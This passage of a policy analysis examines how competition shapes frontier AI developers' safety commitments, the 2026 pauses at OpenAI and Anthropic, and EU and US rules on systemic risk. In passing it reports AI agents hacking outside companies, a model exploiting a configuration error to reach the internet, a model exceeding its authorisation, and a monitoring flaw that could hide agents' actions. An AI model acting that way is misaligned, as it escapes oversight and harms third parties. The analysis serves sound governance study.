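| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
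| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

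Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to finish highly capable models, and one competitor has strong protections while the other has weak ones. Anthropic has no lead and one competitor has weak protections, so neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies. The lead matters much as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a team that is further ahead can take more precautions.

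In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation, as well as competition. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but an unclear result persuaded few people. Some protections might also be impossible for one company to provide alone. RAND, a research organisation cited by Anthropic, had described its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

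Better tests might have reduced the competitive problem, because a decisive result could have given rivals and governments a reason to act together. The results were ambiguous, so Anthropic had to decide whether to accept the disadvantage of acting alone.

People disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. The person who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that earlier versions of the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for making the commitments seem firmer. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy from the start, and that employees had never described the commitment as conditional. An executive told TIME that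 unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Under the new policy, even without a lead, Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if all its competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* therefore overstates the change by presenting the policy as an end to pauses whenever Anthropic lacks a lead. In April, Anthropic (2026) also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

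The rewrite is the clearest evidence that competition affects how a developer plans to respond to tests, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason in its own policy. But the rewrite changed a promise about future models, so it does not show that Anthropic has released a model it would otherwise have held back.

The new policy also includes a small structural assessment in the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes regularly on its models. If the risk from the industry's models is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must compare its capabilities and protections with those of competitors in the report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If that argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. No test of a single model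 could supply this comparison. However, Anthropic decides when the requirement applies, and it may know little about its competitors' protections.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that year both companies stopped valuable work, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition always keeps developers from acting on test results. OpenAI's tests of Astra, then an unreleased model, showed cyber skills so strong that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

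Eight days later OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown, which followed the Astra results and its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on models intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported significant costs and delays, and new monitoring that added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

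In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The same month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments in August, after its models breached outside organisations' systems during tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that it also delayed pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text, for new frontier models.

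| Company | What it stopped | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber results | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber results | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Its models' breaches of outside systems | Several weeks |
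| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of the model's behaviour | Open-ended |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of new frontier models | No incident, according to Anthropic | Six weeks |

OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It also wrote that it had made such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. In August, PYMNTS had contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration in the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

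But most of the pauses followed incidents, and an incident changes a company's incentives. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company's systems has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and frightened customers, so pausing may be in its commercial interest. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in 2019 that liability and regulation can relieve structural pressure. The pauses after incidents fit that account at least as well as the idea that developers act on test results whatever their competitors do.

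The decision to restrict Astra was more directly linked to a test. The *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI acted on a preliminary result before making a final determination. But the attack on Hugging Face only weeks earlier may have made managers more willing to take a worrying score seriously.

GPT-6.1 Astra is perhaps the best evidence against the pessimistic view. The company gave up a planned product, reportedly because of how the model behaved in tests. But safety and profit may both have favoured that decision, since business customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its authority. A harder case would be a model that customers wanted and that endangered mainly other people.

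The pauses were also short, apart from the shelved release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the September pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training.

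A short pause may be enough if it fixes the problem, but outsiders could not confirm that this one had. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published their findings, three weeks after training resumed.

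The public record is also skewed, because a company has good reason to publicise a pause and little reason to announce that it saw a worrying result and carried on. Six examples of restraint show that developers sometimes act on evidence of danger, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of worrying results.

### Calls to slow down together

Some people in the industry asked for a slowdown that would not depend on one company's restraint. A July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for coordination. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries.

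Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other developers, but it did not commit to slowing down on its own. This matches the reasoning in its February policy. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but one that slows down alone may lose its place at the frontier.

InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google supported Amodei's call. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, but gave no details.

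Competition law is meant to stop companies from raising prices together, but it could also stop AI developers from agreeing to be more careful. Lawyers warned that if the largest developers agreed to slow down, American authorities could treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thought the companies didn't need one.

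Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that China would pull ahead. Gomez's suspicion is reasonable, since a company in front gains if everyone stops where they are. But a rule could benefit the leading companies and still be necessary, so their motives aren't enough to judge it by. It is more useful to check whether the rule would bind those companies first, as a limit on the most capable models would.

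The calls are evidence that executives feel, or want to appear to feel, a pressure they cannot relieve alone. They are weaker evidence that the companies would slow down if everyone else agreed to, because executives risk little by making such calls while no agreement exists.

In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, so that more careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. For the first threshold, OpenAI wanted the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traced the proposal to an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for shared measures of progress and monitoring.

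OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers its perplexity to 2. This model-level test doesn't measure rivalry between companies, but it could help reduce it, because they can hardly agree to stop at a threshold unless they can all tell when one of them has crossed it.

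Perplexity is not yet good enough for that purpose. As InfoCom reported, Pachocki acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Companies may, for example, split text into pieces of different sizes, which changes the score. OpenAI published its own figures despite their commercial sensitivity, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Publishing such figures may also prompt rivals to hurry, as Shevlane and colleagues feared.

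### Evidence from a costly delay

The most convincing evidence that developers act on tests despite competition would be a company delaying a model's release for a long time while its rivals released comparable models. The company would have to publish its threshold before testing, and the test result would have to be the only reason for the delay, rather than an incident or legal order. The delay would also have to continue after customers began to leave. One such case would show that restraint is possible under pressure, and several from different companies would suggest that it is normal.

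OpenAI's competitor clause could provide evidence on the other side. If the company announced that it was lowering its safeguards because a rival had none, the same test score would have led to weaker protection purely because of competition. An even clearer example would be a company releasing a model that had failed the company's own test and citing its rivals as the reason.

Researchers can study testing time without waiting for a dramatic case. For each release, a company could record when testing began and ended, what date managers had originally planned, and when competitors launched products. Suppose that models of similar novelty usually got 30 days of testing, but only 12 when a rival had launched something in the previous month. Automation would not easily explain that gap, because it should save about as much time whether or not a rival had just launched. The outside assessors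 that OpenAI has agreed to admit could collect these dates if the company let them look at schedules as well as models.

Anthropic's policy could provide an unusually clear test of whether competing developers act on what model tests show. If the company were delaying a highly capable model while it had a lead, and a competitor with weak protections caught up, the policy would stop requiring the delay even though the model and its test results had not changed.

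## Who is required to assess structural risk

The European Union, California and New York each define the harms that developers of advanced AI must assess. None of the definitions uses the term "structural risk", so developers are legally required to assess it only to the extent that the wording covers it.

### The European definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring anyone to assess structural risk. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definition of this term.

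The sentence begins with a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better one. Suppose thousands of employers stop hiring junior staff because a cheap model, two years behind the best, can do the work. The effect on society could be large, but it would be hard to call it specific to high-impact capabilities.

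The middle part of the definition is broader. It requires the risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The Act doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or require intent to harm. The damage can build up over years, and lost jobs or weaker competition could qualify.

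Finally, the effects must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to the people who use them. This fits the case where hundreds of products depend on one model, but not the nuclear scenario from 2019, in which fear spreads from one government to another outside any value chain. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

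The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, differ on what systemic risk depends on. The European Commission's *Recital 111* states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which ties them to the model. Recital 110, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the risks grow with a model's reach and that release and distribution strategies influence them. Launching early because of a rival is a choice about release, so an assessment could include racing as something that makes another risk worse. That is close to Clarke's idea of structure as a perspective. Recital 110 is harder to read as making the race a risk in its own right.

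Capability also determines which developers have the duty. Under the Act's classification rules (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 51*), a model poses systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold above which a model is presumed to have such capabilities. A developer may therefore have to assess risks to society as a whole mainly because its model did well on a model-level test.

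### Two routes onto a developer's list

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies that sign the Code must always assess four specified risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists these as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories must also identify other risks that could come from the model, analyse the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic.

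Structural risks can get onto the list mainly through this open search. The search starts from the same broad types of harm as the Act, and ALLAI's examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. The Code's first appendix also mentions economic security and concentration of power, so a developer could list the possibility that a few AI companies come to control most skilled work. It could also list unemployment under economic security or harm to society.

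Competition between developers fits the Code less easily, because the Code covers risks "stemming from the model". A model can concentrate power if only one company has that model, but a race results from what several companies expect of one another, so a signatory could leave it out of its assessment in good faith.

Signatories also have a reason to keep their lists short. For each risk a company adds, such as unemployment, it must write scenarios, gather information from outside the model, run model evaluations, model and estimate the risk, and keep monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers only the four specified risks. OpenAI may have considered others in unpublished reports, but its public framework suggests that the open search has had little effect so far.

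A developer that added a structural risk could assess it under the Code using information from outside the model, which can include market analyses, past incidents and forecasts of general trends. The Code also instructs signatories to take account of how quickly people are adopting models and where research is heading, particularly when poor data prevent a complete assessment. Model evaluation is only one part of the analysis, so the Code doesn't depend on a model-level test for structural risk.

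The Code has limited legal force. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary but says that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. But the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Either way, a company that assessed only the four specified risks could be criticised for a careless search, but the regulator would have to show that the company had missed something.

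### Deaths, dollars and single incidents

The American laws define the harms they cover with numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to address "catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, uses a similar concept, "critical harm".

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as first passed |
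|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "Significant impact" on the EU market | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| Single incident required | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Link to the AI | Specific to high-impact capabilities | The developer's activity with the model materially contributes | The developer's activity with the model causes or materially enables the harm |
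| Kind of event | Any whose effects can spread along the value chain | Expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or loss of control | A weapon of mass destruction, or unsupervised conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it |

California's single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates, such as a slow fall in employment. Lost wages also aren't property damage, even if a single incident causes them.

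Neither state requires the model to be the direct or only cause, and a material contribution could include one step in a long chain. The list of qualifying events excludes more structural harms than the causal wording does. In the nuclear scenario, an AI might contribute materially to a single incident that kills millions of people. The war would still fall outside the definition, because the AI would not have helped anyone build a weapon, committed a crime without supervision or escaped anyone's control.

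A race between developers could still lead to a harm that California's law covers. For example, a company might skip tests, release a model, and then lose control of it. The law would require the company to assess the loss of control, but not to examine the race that led it to skip the tests.

The original text of New York's act had no single-incident rule, but its list of events would still have excluded the same war and job losses. Amendments in 2026 brought the definition close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so of the two definitions, only California's was in force in December 2026.

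### What developers and public bodies can each see

The best argument for giving the task to developers is that they learn some things first. A company that runs a chatbot may notice that accounting firms have started sending it work they used to give to trainees, months before a regulator without the company's records could see the effect in official payroll statistics. The company also decides when to release a model and to whom, so it can act on what it finds.

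But a developer's records cover only its own customers. If the accounting firms switch to a competitor, the developer sees use fall, even though the effect on trainees may be the same. Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid unwelcome findings, and Reuel and colleagues found that many don't report even the environmental impacts they are well placed to measure.

A public body can compare records from different companies. Suppose three developers each cut their testing from 30 days to 20. The first does so because it has automated some of the work, the second because it hears about the first, and the third because it is afraid of falling behind both. Each company's files contain one decision with a reasonable explanation. Only someone with the dates from all three can see that the cuts followed one another.

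The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can already make some comparisons of this kind. Signatories to the Code must give it unredacted access to their safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them. Each framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has already reached. The office can therefore hold several competitors' private timelines at once, which none of the competitors should be able to do, but the Code does not instruct it to use them to look for racing.

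Public bodies can also change incentives, for example by setting a minimum testing period for all companies. This argument is weaker between countries, because a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead is also a competitor and may not welcome a report that describes it as one.

The United Kingdom has approached the problem by funding research. In October 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, opened a grants programme for "systemic AI safety". The first round offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 projects, £4 million in all, from a planned fund of £8.5 million. The institute wanted research on the systems in which people use AI, such as healthcare, energy and finance, and on threats to them such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and unexpected failures.

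This is public work on the setting around the model, and it didn't depend on a developer volunteering. But it mostly concerns how well society can withstand harm. A hospital may learn to cope when its AI fails without anyone asking why competition made it buy the system so early. Grants also don't require anyone to assess anything. Researchers choose what to propose, and nobody has to continue when the money runs out.

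### Assessing a company instead of a model

An assessor can also examine a company. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts a framework that earlier researchers designed to measure how well a country can cope with harm from AI, and tried out on Australia. The adapted version examines how a company's decisions about AI agents make society more or less able to cope. It focuses on companies that deploy agents, whether or not they also train the underlying models.

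They defined 16 indicators:

| What the indicators concern | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Society's exposure | How widely the company deploys agents; how much agents may do without approval; whether the company presents them as workers; which uses it rules out |
| Response to a failure | Ways to stop an agent; logs of its behaviour; human review of risky decisions; repair of harm |
| Longer-term preparation | Verified identities for agents; public incident reports; rewards for finding flaws; risk thresholds; capability evaluations; outside red teaming |
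| Lasting change | Defensive tools for others; controls for customers |

Only a few of the indicators involve model-level tests. The researchers derived most of them from recommendations by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and added others where they thought the recommendations were thin.

They chose Microsoft for a trial, partly because it publishes a lot about its agents. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 passages. Microsoft's documents were strongest on verified identities, capability evaluations and defensive security products, all of which help it sell agents. They were weaker on fixed limits, emergency shutdown, incident disclosure and redress for people harmed by agents. Many risky uses trigger an internal review rather than a ban. Microsoft also describes a progression from assistants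 towards highly autonomous "digital workers".

Simons and colleagues conclude that coverage was weakest where a commitment would conflict with commercial interests. This is the most relevant finding for structural risk because it concerns what the company has an incentive to leave out. But they studied only one company and explained the pattern after seeing it. To test the explanation, they would need to compare companies with different incentives, such as a firm whose customers demand a shutdown guarantee. They acknowledge that the result cannot be generalised and propose such comparisons for later work.

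The number of passages is a poor guide to the strength of a commitment. Risk thresholds had the most matches of any indicator, with 25, yet Microsoft's stated response to a model at the critical level is further review and mitigation, which does not rule out deployment. Repair of harm had 15, but "remediation" in these documents usually means fixing a security problem rather than compensating somebody. Simons and colleagues suggest that the density of evidence could one day show where a company's governance fits its product line, but judging by their results, somebody would still have to read the passages.

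Two readers might judge the same documents differently. The paper's discussion says that Microsoft's documents did not cover rapid intervention, but its table of evidence lists automated containment and checks that stop an agent's risky actions. The researchers have not yet tested whether independent coders would reach the same judgements. They also used only public documents, so a company may have commitments it hasn't published, or may never have carried out those it has.

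An outside group can evidently assess a company without its permission, and could repeat the assessment every year. This would show how much the company discloses about protecting others, but not what pressure the company is under. For that, the group would need internal schedules, sales targets and meeting minutes, which a regulator could demand but a university could not.

### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

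Some of the same researchers had already asked a panel who should deal with AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

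The panel rated 24 risks. One of them, "competitive dynamics", covers developers or states racing to build and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Armstrong and colleagues modelled this part of structural risk. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

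| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practices stay as they are | With pragmatic, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel gave competitive dynamics an average severity rating of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Developers routinely test for those two risks, but there is no model-level test for competitive dynamics.

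The second column is somewhat encouraging. Saeri and colleagues warn that large falls may partly reflect high starting points, since a high estimate has more room to drop. That can't explain why the estimate for competitive dynamics fell further than the one for power centralisation, which started higher. Perhaps the experts think it is easier to calm a race than to disperse concentrated power. However, experts rated only the risks in their own field, so the two estimates come from different groups, and each expert imagined their own set of measures.

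The percentages are opinions and are probably high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who study a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

For nearly all the risks, the panel's median responsibility rating was 4 or 5 out of 5 for both developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI typically got 2 or 3, although the panel considered them among the most vulnerable.

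Saeri and colleagues' ratings don't quite settle who should assess structural risk. They combined three ideas in a single rating: who is obliged to act, who is able to, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. A developer in a race could get a 5 for causing the danger even if it could do little to end it. The question was also about addressing risks rather than assessing them, and even if a company is the right party to change its behaviour, it might be the wrong one to judge whether it needs to.

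Of the 227 experts on the panel who gave an affiliation, 12 worked for governments and nine for leading AI companies. The two groups that the panel held most responsible therefore made up less than a tenth of these experts. Better data might not settle who is responsible, because disagreement about responsibility is often about values.

Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards in a model cannot resolve two structural causes of risk: economies of scale in computing power, and the feedback between commercial and political power. They assign these problems to competition policy and labour protection rather than to developers' safety teams. The argument is reasonable, but it is an interpretation of the experts' comments, since the survey had no question about which remedies would work.

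They also see how sharing the task could fail. Developers under competitive pressure may lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups may weaken together instead of making up for each other's failings. One panellist described regulators as highly vulnerable to the race, because a change of political climate can change a government institute's priorities. Another proposed an arrangement outside both groups, in which developers would jointly own an insurance company and use it to set minimum standards and police one another. The insurer would have a financial reason to notice when its members cut corners, at least for harms it covered. This panellist was less sure about races between countries.

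### Evidence for one assignment or the other

The AI Office could compare the timelines that EU signatories must prepare to find out whether a public body sees something that developers miss. If one company regularly shortened its estimate soon after a rival had privately done the same, the Office would have evidence of racing that no single company could have produced. It would first have to allow for news that reached every company, such as a technical breakthrough or a public launch. If the estimates then appeared to move independently, comparing them would have added little evidence about racing.

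The comparison could come out differently for effects on work. One team would get a developer's usage records, another would get payroll data from many employers, and both would predict hiring in the same occupations over the following year. If the team with usage records did clearly better, that would favour giving developers a larger role in the assessment. If the payroll team did as well or better, a labour ministry could assess these effects without waiting for a developer's cooperation.

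Even an accurate assessment is inadequate if it omits risks that would embarrass the assessor. The AI Office could check for such omissions by counting how often signatories' assessments include risks beyond the four specified ones, and then assessing a few of the omitted risks itself. If it found a serious risk of concentrated power that every developer had omitted, that would be strong evidence against relying on developers to identify risks themselves. A developer listing such a risk and delaying a profitable release because of it would be evidence in favor of relying on them.

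The results might also support dividing the work. If usage records improved the forecasts but developers kept omitting the risks that the records revealed, a law could require developers to hand over the records and a public body to carry out the assessment.
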